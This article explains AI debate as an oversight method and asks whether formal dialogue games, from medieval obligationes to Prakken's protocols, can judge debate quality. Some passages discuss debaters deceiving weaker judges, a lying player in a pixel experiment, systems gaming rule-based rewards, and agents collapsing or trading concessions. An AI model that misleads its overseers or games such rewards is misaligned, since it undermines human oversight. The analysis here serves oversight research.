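# Formal dialogue games as a standard for judging AI debate

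## What is AI debate, and what would it mean to judge its quality by a dialogue game?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less or reasons less well than they do, and the judge picks a winner. Proponents hope that the argument will bring out what the judge needs to decide correctly. An onlooker cannot easily see whether a particular debate did this, so anyone who wants to rely on debate for oversight needs a way to tell good debates from bad ones.

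Philosophers and logicians worked on a similar problem long before machines could argue. They wrote systems of rules for reasoned dispute, now called dialogue games, which specify what a speaker may say at each point in a conversation, what each utterance commits the speaker to, and how the conversation ends. Dialogue games are therefore a candidate standard for judging AI debate, although they were designed for other purposes.

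### The 2018 proposal

Three OpenAI researchers, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to train AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to judge directly. For some tasks, a person can show the system what to do. For harder ones, the person can only judge the result. For still harder ones, the person can't judge the result either, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but it might be mistaken, and someone would then have to point that out too. In a debate, two systems continue this exchange until it reaches something the person can judge.

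In the simplest version of AI debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and the systems learn it by self-play, competing against copies of themselves, as the strongest Go programs did. After training, the system can answer without a debate, because the earlier debates have already shaped its answer.

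Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the choice of a holiday destination. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the single line of argument that two strong opponents chose to contest, not every consideration about Alaska and Bali. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice answers Bali with "wait, no, Hawaii", Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule is unnatural in human discussion, where people learn from each other as they talk.

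The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and treats it as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) stated the assumption slightly differently, as telling the truth being easier than lying. It asked whether this holds for statements that nobody can readily fact-check, and whether people can judge fairly when the debaters surpass them at persuasion and deception.

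The theoretical argument for optimism is an analogy with computational complexity, in which a fast algorithm H replaces the human judge. On its own, H can decide only easy questions. If one system supplies a candidate solution x for H to check, H can settle any question whose solutions are easy to verify, the class called NP. If an opponent may then answer with any objection y, the first system wins only if some x survives every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) for a question q. Each further round extends this alternation of "some" and "every". If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect play lets H settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

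Suppose, for example, that Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false. Bob picks out a false one, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes only about n halvings. This works only if Bob can tell which half is wrong, and Irving and colleagues present the construction as an analogy, not as a forecast of what trained systems will be able to do.

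"AI Safety via Debate" reports one small machine experiment. The judge was an image classifier that could identify a handwritten digit from six randomly chosen pixels 59.4% of the time. Two players saw the whole image and revealed three pixels each, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name the false digit before play began, but only 74.4% when the liar could change it during play. A liar who had to commit could still choose any of the nine false digits, and lost only the freedom to switch between them. Pixels cannot be false in the way that sentences can, so the result is weak evidence about debates in natural language. Still, it is an early hint that holding debaters to what they have said, the basic device of a dialogue game, can matter.

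OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a web post announcing the paper of the same title, warned that self-play is not guaranteed to arrive at correct statements and that people might be poor judges who believe whatever they want to.

### Debate with and without a judge

Researchers also use the word "debate" for a different method, multi-agent debate, in which several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers over a few rounds and revise their own. The group's answer comes from consensus or a vote, usually without a judge. The purpose is to get more accurate answers, and no agent has to be weaker than another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this from judge-mediated debate, in which the participants address a human or AI judge who must decide which answer or claim is correct. Judge-mediated debate is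 the form people propose for oversight.

Experiments on group discussion and on zero-sum debate both bear on whether AI systems can argue well, but a result from one may not hold for the other. An agent in a group discussion typically loses nothing by agreeing with its neighbours, whereas a debater in the zero-sum game loses by giving in. So if agents in a group drop correct answers too readily, a debater trained to win would not necessarily do the same, and might instead defend a bad answer to the end. Experiments on groups without a judge also cannot test whether a clever debater would mislead a weaker listener, which is the main worry about oversight.

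Judge-mediated debates also differ in their incentives. In the version that Elasky and colleagues tested, one system proposes a solution and a critic says whether it agrees. Both can win or both can lose, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and neither system has to defend a position it would reject. An experiment's incentives therefore need checking before its results count as evidence for or against the 2018 design.

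### Why the right answer is not enough

In an invented example, two AI systems, Ana and Ben, argue before a building inspector about whether a hall's fire door is legal. The inspector has not seen the plans. Ana says the door is legal. Ben says it is not, because it opens inwards. Ana asks why that matters, and Ben replies that the local code requires outward-opening doors in any room for more than fifty people, and that the plans give this hall a capacity of eighty. Ana checks the figure, finds it correct and withdraws the claim. The inspector correctly rules that the door is illegal.

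The middle of the debate could go differently. Ben might say that the door opens inwards, and Ana might answer, "You clearly know the code better than I do, so I agree." Or Ana might offer to give up on the door if Ben stops objecting to the sprinklers, and Ben might accept. In both cases, the inspector still correctly rules that the door is illegal.

Scoring these debates by their final answers would give all three full marks. But suppose the hall held only forty people. Ben's argument from the code would then have failed, and Ana could have shown the inspector why. The polite surrender and the bargain would have gone as before, and the inspector would have reached the same verdict, which would now be wrong. Ana's surrender is an example of collapse, in which the disagreement ends because one side gives in without being given a reason that bears on the point. The deal over the sprinklers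 is concession trading, in which each side grants a point in exchange for another rather than because of a reason.

Conversely, Ana and Ben might argue flawlessly from plans that misstate the size of the hall, and so lead the inspector to a false conclusion.

In an experiment, researchers usually know the correct answer and can count how often the judge finds it. But Irving and colleagues designed debate for situations where the judge has no answer key and must rely on what the debaters say. A measure of quality based on the exchange itself would therefore be useful.

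### Where dialogue games come from

A dialogue game treats each utterance as a type of move, such as making a claim, challenging one, giving a reason, conceding or retracting. Most such games also keep a commitment store, a public record of the propositions each speaker is currently bound to defend. In *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, Prakken (2006) borrows the linguist Lauri Carlson's comparison that logic defines when a proposition is true, while a dialogue system defines when an utterance is appropriate. An utterance is appropriate if it furthers the purpose of the conversation, so a remark that belongs in a negotiation may be out of place in an argument about facts.

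European logicians were already writing treatises in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries on a form of disputation called *obligationes*. *Medieval Disputationes de obligationibus as Formal Dialogue Systems* (Uckelman 2012) reconstructs it in modern notation. An opponent puts forward a starting proposition, usually a false one. If the respondent accepts it, the opponent puts forward further propositions, one at a time. The respondent must grant whatever follows from the starting proposition and the answers already given, and deny whatever conflicts with them. If a proposition is logically unconnected to these, the respondent must answer it honestly, granting it if it is true, denying it if it is false, and expressing doubt if they don't know. When the opponent calls "*Cedat tempus*" ("Time's up"), the two check whether the respondent kept the rules.

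The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* gives an example in which a respondent follows these rules at every step and still has to grant a new falsehood. The respondent, who is not in Rome and is not a bishop, accepts "You are in Rome" as the starting point. The opponent then offers "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop". The respondent grants this because it does not follow from the starting point and is true, as the respondent is not in Rome. The opponent next offers "You are a bishop", which the respondent has to grant because it follows from the two propositions already accepted. Walter Burley, whose treatise of about 1302 gives these rules, saw no problem with this result because the exercise tested coherence, not truth. Richard Kilvington, another fourteenth-century logician, objected that the respondent should grant only those falsehoods that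 would be true if the starting point were true. An AI system checked by rules like Burley's could likewise follow every rule and still assert something false.

The modern subject began with the Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin, who published the book *Fallacies* in 1970 and a paper on dialogue in 1971. Hamblin named the field "formal dialectic". Hamblin thought the textbooks of the day dealt poorly with bad arguments. According to notes on the book from McMaster University, some fallacies break no rule of formal logic. Begging the question is one, because a conclusion always follows from itself. Hamblin proposed extending logic to cover the conversation in which an argument occurs, so that a fallacy could count as breaking the rules of dialogue. The medieval game is one of the three systems the book describes.

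Hamblin also introduced the commitment store, as "a kind of persona of beliefs" that need not match what the speaker thinks. Prakken (2017), in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, gives the example of a defendant who publicly maintains innocence while knowing otherwise. Separating commitments from beliefs suits AI debate because an observer can record what a system has asserted without first finding out what, if anything, it believes. It also means that a consistent record doesn't show that the system is sincere.

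Computer scientists began using these systems in the early 1990s. In law, Gordon's *The Pleadings Game* modelled the stage of a civil case at which the parties work out what they disagree about. The game ends with a list of open issues for the court, and it has a winner only if no issues remain. Designers of multi-agent software used the rules of dialogue games to limit which messages a program could send at each turn. General-purpose languages for communication between programs had allowed too many, as McBurney and Parsons (2009) recount in *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation*. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) still gives each software agent a public commitment store on Hamblin's model.

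### Two meanings of "game"

Debate in the 2018 sense and a dialogue game are games in different senses of the word. Economists define a game by its players, the actions open to them and the payoffs from each combination of actions, and then ask what players who care about those payoffs will do. The 2018 proposal is a game of this kind. It puts almost no limits on what the debaters may say, since a statement can be any sentence of moderate length. It relies instead on the payoff, which depends on the judge's decision, to shape what they say.

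A dialogue game has detailed rules about utterances. McBurney and Parsons note that its definition does not include payoffs, and that some dialogue games have no winner or loser. In Prakken's 2006 account, however, a two-person persuasion dialogue, which aims to settle a conflict of opinion by giving reasons, is zero-sum. Its outcome must agree with the speakers' commitments, so a speaker who has withdrawn the claim at issue cannot win, however much an audience liked the speech. In the 2018 game, the judge's opinion is enough to decide the winner.

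Prakken also distinguishes the rules of a dialogue game from the skill of playing it. Chess players can follow every rule and still play badly, and debaters can do the same by giving weak reasons. A dialogue game that only marks moves as allowed or forbidden would therefore be a limited measure of quality. It would also need something like a way to work out who is ahead.

### Three ways to use a standard

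Calling a dialogue game a standard for AI debate could mean that the debaters must follow its rules while they argue. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a platform of this kind, PERSUASIO, where people and language models argue about British politics. The software restricts the types of reply allowed at each turn, updates each side's commitments, and stops the debate when one side concedes the other's opening claim or withdraws its own. Such rules have to be checkable as the debate proceeds, and a bad rule does harm by blocking a good argument.

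Judging a debate by a dialogue game could also mean scoring a finished transcript, whether or not the debaters knew the rules. PERSUASIO does some of this too, since it determines the winner from the formal state of the dialogue, and its ranking of debaters differs markedly from the crowdworkers' ranking. A score can misjudge some transcripts and still be useful if it is informative across many, but it must be connected to something people care about, such as whether the judge ended up believing the truth.

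The most demanding use is as a reward in training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports training models on the outcome of debates. Elasky and colleagues study debate as a way for a weak judge to label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong, and find gains in three of the five model pairings they tried. They point out that wrongly rejecting a good answer only makes the model miss a reward, so it does less harm than accepting a bad one, which trains the model to use flawed reasoning. A reward taken from dialogue rules would run the same risk. If it gave debaters credit for backing every claim with a reason, they could earn that credit with irrelevant reasons. A formula that had scored old transcripts well enough might stop working once systems trained against it.

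## How does a persuasion dialogue game work, move by move?

Persuasion dialogues have many rule sets, written in many notations. In 2006, Prakken put the main ones into a common form so they could be compared.

### The parts of a dialogue system

A dialogue system has two languages. The topic language contains the propositions people argue about, such as "this car is safe", and the negation of each. The communication language contains the acts a speaker can perform on a proposition, such as claiming, challenging or conceding it. A dialogue d is a sequence of moves m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, and each move applies an act from the communication language to something in the topic language.

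A proponent holds that the topic is true, and an opponent doubts it without necessarily holding that it is false. Any other participant is a neutral third party. The game may also have a context, which is fixed knowledge that nobody may dispute, such as the relevant statutes in a lawsuit. A logic determines which reasons support which conclusions.

The central rule set is the protocol, a function P that takes the dialogue so far, d, and returns the legal next moves. Its turn-taking rule determines who may speak next, which can be more than one participant. The dialogue ends when no move is legal, written P(d) = ∅. After every move, effect rules update each participant's commitment store based only on that move and the store's contents just before it. Outcome rules determine the winner and loser, if any.

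A player can win a persuasion dialogue only if it has kept its point of view. To win, a proponent must still have the topic in its commitment store, and an opponent must not have the topic in its own. This makes the two-party game zero-sum, which Prakken suggests may be the main difference between persuasion and cooperative kinds of dialogue such as inquiry.

In what Prakken calls pure persuasion, the participants' commitment stores alone determine the winner. The proponent wins if the opponent concedes the topic, and the opponent wins if the proponent retracts it. Either move ends the dialogue. In what he calls conflict resolution, a participant can lose without giving in, as when a court convicts a defendant who still maintains innocence. AI debate before a judge is similar to the court case, so a dialogue game for it needs a way to pick a winner even when neither side gives in.

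### Six moves and their effect on the record

Most systems use some version of the same six moves. In the table below, C(d) is the speaker's commitment store before the move and C(d,m) is the store after it. The other participant's store does not change.

| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Speaker's store after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | asserts φ | why φ; claim the opposite of φ; concede φ | C(d,m) = C(d) ∪ {φ} |
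| why φ | challenges φ and asks for reasons | φ since S; retract φ | C(d,m) = C(d) |
| φ since S | gives the set of reasons S for φ | why ψ or concede ψ, for any ψ in S; a counterargument | C(d,m) ⊇ C(d) ∪ S |
| concede φ | admits φ | none | C(d,m) = C(d) ∪ {φ} |
| retract φ | gives up commitment to φ | none | C(d,m) = C(d) − {φ} |
| question φ | asks for the other's opinion on φ | claim φ; claim the opposite of φ; retract φ | no standard rule |

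The 2006 list of replies left out counterarguments, although some systems allowed them. Prakken added counterarguments to the list in *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, a later revision of the same review.

The symbol ⊇ in the third row means that the new store contains at least the old one plus the reasons. The row uses ⊇ because systems differ on what else they add. Some add the conclusion φ, since a speaker can use this move to introduce a conclusion that nobody has claimed yet. Others add the link "if S, then φ", so that someone who gives a poor reason is also committed to the claim that it supports the conclusion.

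A challenge adds nothing to the challenger's commitment store, so a participant with nothing to say can keep asking "why?". Claiming φ and conceding φ have the same effect on the store, although we ordinarily expect people to defend what they assert but not what they merely concede. For this reason, several of the systems described below keep separate lists of claims and concessions.

### Paul, Olga and the car

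Prakken tests each system on the same short argument. Paul says his car is safe. Olga asks why, and he answers that it has an airbag. She grants this but says the car is still not safe, because newspapers have reported airbags expanding without cause. Paul accepts that the newspapers said so, but replies that they are unreliable on technical matters. Olga then gives a different reason why the car is not safe, its very high top speed, and Paul admits that he was wrong.

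The next table shows both stores after each move. "Reports" means that newspapers reported the airbag fault, "reliable" means that newspapers are reliable on such matters, and ¬ means "not".

| Move | Paul's store | Olga's store |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paul: claim safe | safe | empty |
| 2. Olga: why safe | safe | empty |
| 3. Paul: safe since airbag | safe, airbag | empty |
| 4. Olga: concede airbag | safe, airbag | airbag |
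| 5. Olga: claim ¬safe | safe, airbag | airbag, ¬safe |
| 6. Paul: why ¬safe | safe, airbag | airbag, ¬safe |
| 7. Olga: ¬safe since reports | safe, airbag | airbag, ¬safe, reports |
| 8. Paul: concede reports | safe, airbag, reports | airbag, ¬safe, reports |
| 9. Paul: so what, since ¬reliable | safe, airbag, reports, ¬reliable | airbag, ¬safe, reports |
| 10. Olga: ¬safe since high top speed | safe, airbag, reports, ¬reliable | airbag, ¬safe, reports, high top speed |
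| 11. Paul: retract safe | airbag, reports, ¬reliable | airbag, ¬safe, reports, high top speed |

Under the rules for pure persuasion, Paul's retraction ends the dialogue and Olga wins, because "safe" is now in neither store. Paul has only stopped maintaining that the car is safe. He has not conceded that it is unsafe, so if the topic had been Olga's own claim, the dispute would still be open.

Paul and Olga attack each other's arguments in different ways. Both of Olga's arguments are rebutting counterarguments, which support the opposite conclusion. Paul's remark about newspapers is an undercutting counterargument. He grants that the reports exist but denies that they support Olga's conclusion, and he offers no new evidence that the car is safe. The philosopher John Pollock introduced this distinction. A speaker can also deny a premise.

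Undercutting makes sense only if arguments are defeasible, meaning that new information can defeat an argument even if all its premises remain true. In classical logic, if the premises imply the conclusion, an opponent can reject the conclusion only by rejecting a premise. A dialogue game built on classical logic therefore has difficulty representing ordinary replies such as "true, but that doesn't prove anything".

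### Public positions and private beliefs

Commitments need not be beliefs, so Paul may still privately think the car is safe after his retraction. In Prakken's specification, each participant may also have a belief base, but nothing links it to the commitment store.

Researchers from Toulouse and Liverpool designed systems in which each software agent has an attitude that limits what it may assert. A "confident" agent may assert anything for which it can construct an argument from its own beliefs and the other side's commitments. A "careful" agent may do so only if it cannot construct a stronger counterargument. A "thoughtful" agent needs an argument that survives all the counterarguments it can construct. Similar attitudes govern what an agent may accept. These strong assumptions about the agents allowed the researchers to prove a good deal about how the dialogues end.

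But these rules fit Paul and Olga badly. If Olga is confident, she may not begin by asking why the car is safe. Because she can construct an argument that it isn't safe, her only legal move is to claim that it isn't, and from then on only her arguments are considered. If she is thoughtful, only Paul's arguments are considered. The rules also require access to each agent's beliefs. Prakken says that a protocol has a public semantics when the legality of a move never depends on beliefs. An outsider with only a transcript can check whether moves are legal only under such a protocol.

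### Working out who is ahead

In real arguments, a participant can nearly always find one more objection, and most arguments stop because people run out of time or agree to leave it there. A dialogue game that someone wins only when the other side gives in would therefore often have no winner. To avoid this, Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, defines a current winner, who exists at every point in the dialogue.

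Each move after the first must reply to a particular earlier move by the other side, so the dialogue forms a tree with the opening claim at its root. A reply either attacks its target with a challenge, reason or counterargument, or surrenders to it with a concession or retraction. An attacking move or opening claim is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". Otherwise it is out. An unanswered attack or opening claim is therefore in. The proponent is ahead when the opening claim is in, and otherwise the opponent is ahead.

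We can apply this rule to the car example if Olga gives her counterarguments directly instead of first claiming "not safe". Paul's claim has no replies at first, so it is in and he is ahead. Olga's "why?" puts it out. Paul answers with the airbag argument, and his claim is in again. Olga's concession about the airbag makes no difference, because she has granted a premise and not the conclusion. Her newspaper argument defeats the airbag argument and puts her ahead. Paul's undercutter defeats the newspaper argument, so the airbag argument and his claim are both in again. Olga then attacks the airbag argument with the car's top speed, and Paul has no answer, so he is already losing when he retracts.

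If he had refused to retract, he would still have been losing. This makes the method attractive for AI debates, which usually run for a fixed number of turns and give a debater trained to win no reason to concede.

Prakken also proves that the method agrees with the underlying logic if the dialogue is finite, contains no surrenders, and includes every counterargument that the stated premises allow. The proponent is then ahead exactly when some argument for the topic is justified on the basis of the premises that face no unanswered challenge and that nobody has withdrawn under challenge. The condition about counterarguments is demanding, and Prakken notes that a player can still lose by mistake, for instance by overlooking an available reply. The result also concerns only what follows from the premises, which may be false.

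The status of the opening claim also determines which moves are relevant. An attack is relevant if it changes that status, and a surrender is relevant if an attack in the same place would have changed it. For example, once Paul has undercut the newspaper argument, Olga can make a relevant move by asking why newspapers are unreliable or by attacking the airbag argument in a new way. If the protocol requires every move to be relevant, the player who is currently losing always has the turn. That player may make some surrenders and then one successful attack, and then the turn passes to the other player.

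This kind of relevance depends only on a move's position, not its content. Prakken's example of an argument that could pass is "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round". The opponent would have to notice that the reason doesn't support the conclusion and attack the argument for it. How well a program judges a debate by the in/out rule therefore depends on the objections the debaters raise, or on the logic that checks whether their reasons support their conclusions.

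### What strict rules cost

Prakken's most liberal protocol lets either party speak at almost any time and reply to any earlier move by the other. It forbids only a few things, such as giving the same reply twice to the same move or taking back a surrender. A participant can therefore wander into side issues, or filibuster by challenging each new premise in turn. Prakken expects people to show some restraint, but he warns that software with its own goals will explore every possibility to avoid losing. Its designers may have to write down rules that people follow without being told. Filibustering can be limited by setting out facts that nobody may challenge, or by letting a third party shift the burden of proof so that the challenger must argue against the claim.

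Protocols at the other extreme allow each participant one move per turn, require it to answer the previous move, and don't let anyone return to earlier moves. They save time but can shut out good arguments. To adapt the car example, suppose Paul calls his car safe because the model did well in a 2008 crash test. Olga objects that the maker recalled the model for faulty brakes. Paul replies that his car is from the 2015 redesign, which the recall didn't cover. Olga now has a strong objection to his first argument, since a 2008 test is weak evidence about a car redesigned in 2015. She couldn't have raised it earlier, because Paul hadn't mentioned the redesign. If each move may receive only one reply, she can't raise it now either, because she already used her reply to bring up the brakes.

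Requiring every move to be relevant avoids that problem, because the rule allows an objection that would put Olga back in front. The rule still stops her from giving two independent objections in one turn, because the first puts her ahead and the second doesn't change who is ahead. Prakken's weaker version allows a move that gives the speaker an additional way of winning or takes one away from the other side. Olga may then raise the newspapers and the top speed together, and Paul has to answer both. The weaker version suits debates where the parties exchange long speeches and cannot interrupt.

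Even the plausible demand that speakers stay consistent can prevent a player from making a winning reply. In Prakken's example, a proponent gives a reason, is challenged on it and switches to a different reason, leaving the first in the commitment store. Later the proponent needs the negation of the first reason to defeat an objection. Asserting it would make the store inconsistent, and the proponent can't legally retract the old reason because the retraction is irrelevant at that point.

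Cross-examination is also difficult for any system in which each move must name its target. In Prakken's example, a witness says that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether the day fell in the summer holiday, before pointing out that students are away in summer. The early questions work because the witness cannot see what they are aimed at.

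### DC and DE

Mackenzie (1979) designed the game DC in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* to study how a dialogue could rule out begging the question. When a participant challenges a proposition, the challenge goes on record, and the other side may not use that proposition as a reason while the challenge stands. Suppose Olga asks Paul why he thinks his car is safe, and he says it is well built. If she then asks why he thinks it is well built, he cannot answer that it is safe. A challenged speaker must respond by withdrawing the proposition, giving a reason for it, or pointing out that the challenger's own commitments already imply it.

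DC is otherwise very loose. As Prakken shows, one player may make a claim, the other may reply with an unrelated claim, and the first may then ask about something else. DC has no rules for ending or winning a dialogue. Wells and Reed (2012), in *A domain specific language for describing diverse systems of dialogue*, attribute this to DC's purpose, which was to study fallacies, and advise against using it as a protocol between software agents without adding those rules.

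DC's most unusual feature is that silence counts as consent. A claim goes into both players' stores, and it stays in the hearer's store until the hearer challenges or withdraws it. Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, tested DC in practice by having two programs, Simon and Chris, argue about capital punishment. The programs picked at random from a pool of candidate moves, and an automatic referee blocked illegal ones. In four transcripts the programs made 258 legal moves, of which the researchers judged 19 to be fallacious. The referee intervened 35 times, and the researchers judged 24 of those interventions to be wrong.

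The referee blocked legitimate moves and allowed illegitimate ones. Simon said that capital punishment was acceptable and Chris said that it was not. Both claims were now in Chris's store, so Simon demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction, although Chris had never contradicted himself. In another exchange, Simon asked Chris whether capital punishment was acceptable. To prevent pointless repetition, DC bans repeating anything that is already in both stores. Both "acceptable" and "not acceptable" were, so the referee rejected yes and no, and Chris had to abandon his position and say that he wasn't sure. The ban on question-begging also caused errors. The referee blocked a reason because Simon had once challenged it, although Chris had since defended it and Simon had not objected to the defence. Elsewhere it let Chris support a claim with the very thesis in dispute, because nobody had formally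 challenged that thesis.

Yuan and colleagues repaired the rules and called the result DE. Each player has separate lists for assertions and concessions, and opponents can challenge only the assertions. Claiming something removes its negation from the speaker's concessions. Players may repeat an agreed statement to answer a question or a challenge. A reason given in answer to a challenge must be new to the challenger, already among the challenger's commitments, or a direct consequence of them.

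In three transcripts with 146 legal moves, the researchers found no question-begging and agreed with all ten of the referee's interventions. Spurious contradictions still occurred. For example, after Simon claimed that capital punishment was acceptable, Chris's denial was added to Simon's concessions, which let Chris accuse Simon of inconsistency. DE also let Simon argue that scientific techniques guarantee the success of justice because murderers should receive capital punishment. Chris could have challenged the link, but the rules did not require him to.

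These samples are small, and the same researchers wrote DE and decided what counted as a fallacy. Random play exposes gaps in a rule set well, but it doesn't show how often competent arguers would encounter them. The transcripts do show that complying with DC is a poor sign of good argument, since the referee was wrong more often than right.

### Permissive and rigorous persuasion

In their 1995 book *Commitment in Dialogue*, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe designed a permissive game and a rigorous one. Participants use the permissive game to explore what each side really holds. In the rigorous game, they take a single issue and work out what follows from commitments they have already stated. Walton and Krabbe also combined the two, so that a permissive discussion can contain rigorous stretches.

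In the permissive game, a participant must respond in the next turn to everything the other side has said except its concessions. For an argument, that means conceding or challenging every premise, even an unspoken one. If a participant's commitments imply something the other side has asserted, the participant must concede it or retract one of the commitments that imply it, so nobody can accept all the premises of an argument and still reject its conclusion.

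These rules are too strict for Paul and Olga's conversation. When Paul says that the car is safe because it has an airbag, Olga has to respond to the unspoken premise that an airbag makes a car safe. If she concedes it, she must also concede that the car is safe or take back one of her concessions. If she challenges it, Paul has to defend it, which he never does in the original conversation. Paul also cannot undercut the newspaper argument, because the game uses classical logic and so has no counterarguments. Prakken concludes that the example does not fit the game naturally.

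Walton and Krabbe pay special attention to retraction in both of their games. Krabbe (1999) points out in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* that argument is impossible with someone who takes back admissions whenever they become inconvenient. But never retracting anything is unreasonable, and no dispute can end unless one side changes its mind. He therefore varies the rules with the kind of dialogue and the kind of commitment, and attaches consequences to retraction. A player who withdraws the initial thesis loses the dialogue, or at least part of it. Withdrawing one premise of an argument also withdraws the premises that work together with it, along with any reasons given for it.

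In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold, because John told him that the almanac predicts it. Olga doubts the almanac. Peter drops it and points to the weather reports, and Olga then asks whether John can be trusted. Her question is now pointless under Krabbe's rule, because it attacks a commitment that Peter no longer has. It also fails Prakken's relevance test, because it cannot change the status of Peter's opening claim.

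The permissive game also includes "dark-side" commitments, which participants hold without having stated them and perhaps without knowing it. Discussion may reveal these commitments, and Krabbe counts the resulting self-knowledge as a benefit. One possible rule bars a participant from retracting such a commitment in the dialogue that uncovered it. A program can apply rules of this kind only if it has access to the hidden store of these commitments. When Wells and Reed rewrote a version of the permissive game in a form that software could read, they found that it had rules for consulting this store but none for filling it.

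Wells and Reed also describe a game of Walton's, CB+, which penalizes bad conduct instead of prohibiting it. A player may deny being committed to something that follows from earlier commitments, but risks losing the points scored so far. Prakken's in/out rule treats an unanswered challenge similarly. Paul may leave one unanswered for as long as he likes, but he may be losing in the meantime. Penalties are more useful than prohibitions for scoring finished transcripts, because a debater who did not know the rules will have broken some of them, and a verdict of "illegal" would end the assessment at a point worth examining.

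None of these penalties requires a speaker to explain a retraction. Krabbe holds that an arguer who gives in need not say why. In his shortest example, Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding, Olga asks why, and Peter answers, "Well, maybe not." Krabbe counts this as a correct and successful dialogue, although neither speaker has given a reason.

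## How can persuasion be told apart from negotiation, traded concessions and collapse?

If Peter can drop his claim in Krabbe's dialogue about the skating weather without a reason and still have argued correctly, the rules for claiming, challenging and retracting don't distinguish a speaker who was persuaded by an objection from one who gave up. Argumentation theorists have a broader tool, which classifies conversations by the speakers' goals.

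### Six types of dialogue

*Commitment in Dialogue*, by Walton and Krabbe, distinguished six types of dialogue. The table below condenses their classification as reprinted in Walton and Macagno (2007), *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*.

| Type | Starting situation | What each participant wants | Shared goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | conflicting points of view | to persuade the other side | to resolve the conflict by verbal means |
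| Negotiation | conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | to get the most for oneself | to make a deal |
| Inquiry | general ignorance | to find a proof or destroy one | to increase knowledge and agreement |
| Deliberation | a need for action | to influence the outcome | to reach a decision |
| Information-seeking | one person's ignorance | to gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge | to spread knowledge |
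| Eristic (quarrelling) | conflict and antagonism | to hit the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers | to reach a provisional accommodation |

Real conversations mix these types. McBurney and Parsons give the example of a purchase, which may begin with a request for information, turn into an argument about whether some feature of the product matters, and finish with haggling. The buyer and seller may not notice the changes. McBurney and Parsons also object to saying that a dialogue has a goal, because only participants have goals, and theirs may differ from the dialogue's official purpose. For example, someone can enter a negotiation to delay a deal.

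In AI debate, the shared goal belongs mainly to the designers, who want the judge to learn something, while each debater wants the judge's vote. Walton and Krabbe classify debate as a mix of persuasion and quarrelling, since the speakers address a third party and fairly loose rules let them attack each other directly. Calling AI debate a persuasion dialogue is therefore a statement about how it should go.

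Persuasion can also be hard to tell apart from deliberation. Walton, in *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, considers a debate on whether colleges should ban fraternities. It sounds like deliberation because it concerns an action, but the debaters have no power to ban anything, so they are trying to persuade. Two AI systems that argue about whether to install a piece of software are also trying to persuade if someone else will decide.

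In persuasion, a commitment is a stand on whether something is true, whereas in negotiation, as Walton and Macagno explain, it is a concession of goods or services made to get a comparable concession from the other party. A judge who mistakes such a concession for an admission that a claim is true may feel better informed without having learned anything about the question.

### When a conversation changes type

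Some dialogue shifts are helpful. In an example that Walton retells, two agents deliberate about how to hang a picture. They work out that they need a hammer and a nail, then negotiate over who will fetch which. Walton and Krabbe call this kind of negotiation embedded, because it helps the larger conversation reach its goal. The agents trade errands without changing their conclusion about the best way to hang the picture.

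Walton and Macagno describe a negotiation that has to pause for a different kind of conversation. A contractor wants to dig a house's foundations two feet deep, but the owner thinks five feet is more usual. The contractor replies that the owner got steel girders for the roof, so it is now the owner's turn to concede. A sensible owner refuses and asks about government standards, the neighbouring buildings and the risk of earthquakes. The girders were a fair thing to bargain over, but they have no bearing on how deep a foundation must be to hold up a house. Once the two know what depth is safe, they can go back to negotiating.

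A threat can turn persuasion into negotiation. In another of their examples, a union leader arguing for a pay rise warns that angry workers may go on strike, and the president of the board replies that his colleagues would sooner close the business. Such threats are normal in bargaining, but they don't show that the workers deserve more money.

Walton and Macagno also count some appeals to authority as shifts. Asking whether someone claims to know better than a certain doctor, for example, turns an argument into a consultation, in which one person listens to another who knows more. A transcript in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) shows something similar among AI agents that had to rank equipment for survival on the Moon and knew which of them was the expert. Two others said they disagreed about particular items, such as the signal flares, but adopted the expert's ranking anyway.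 Deferring may have been wise, but an onlooker who wanted to know where the flares belong, and why, would have learned only what the expert thought.

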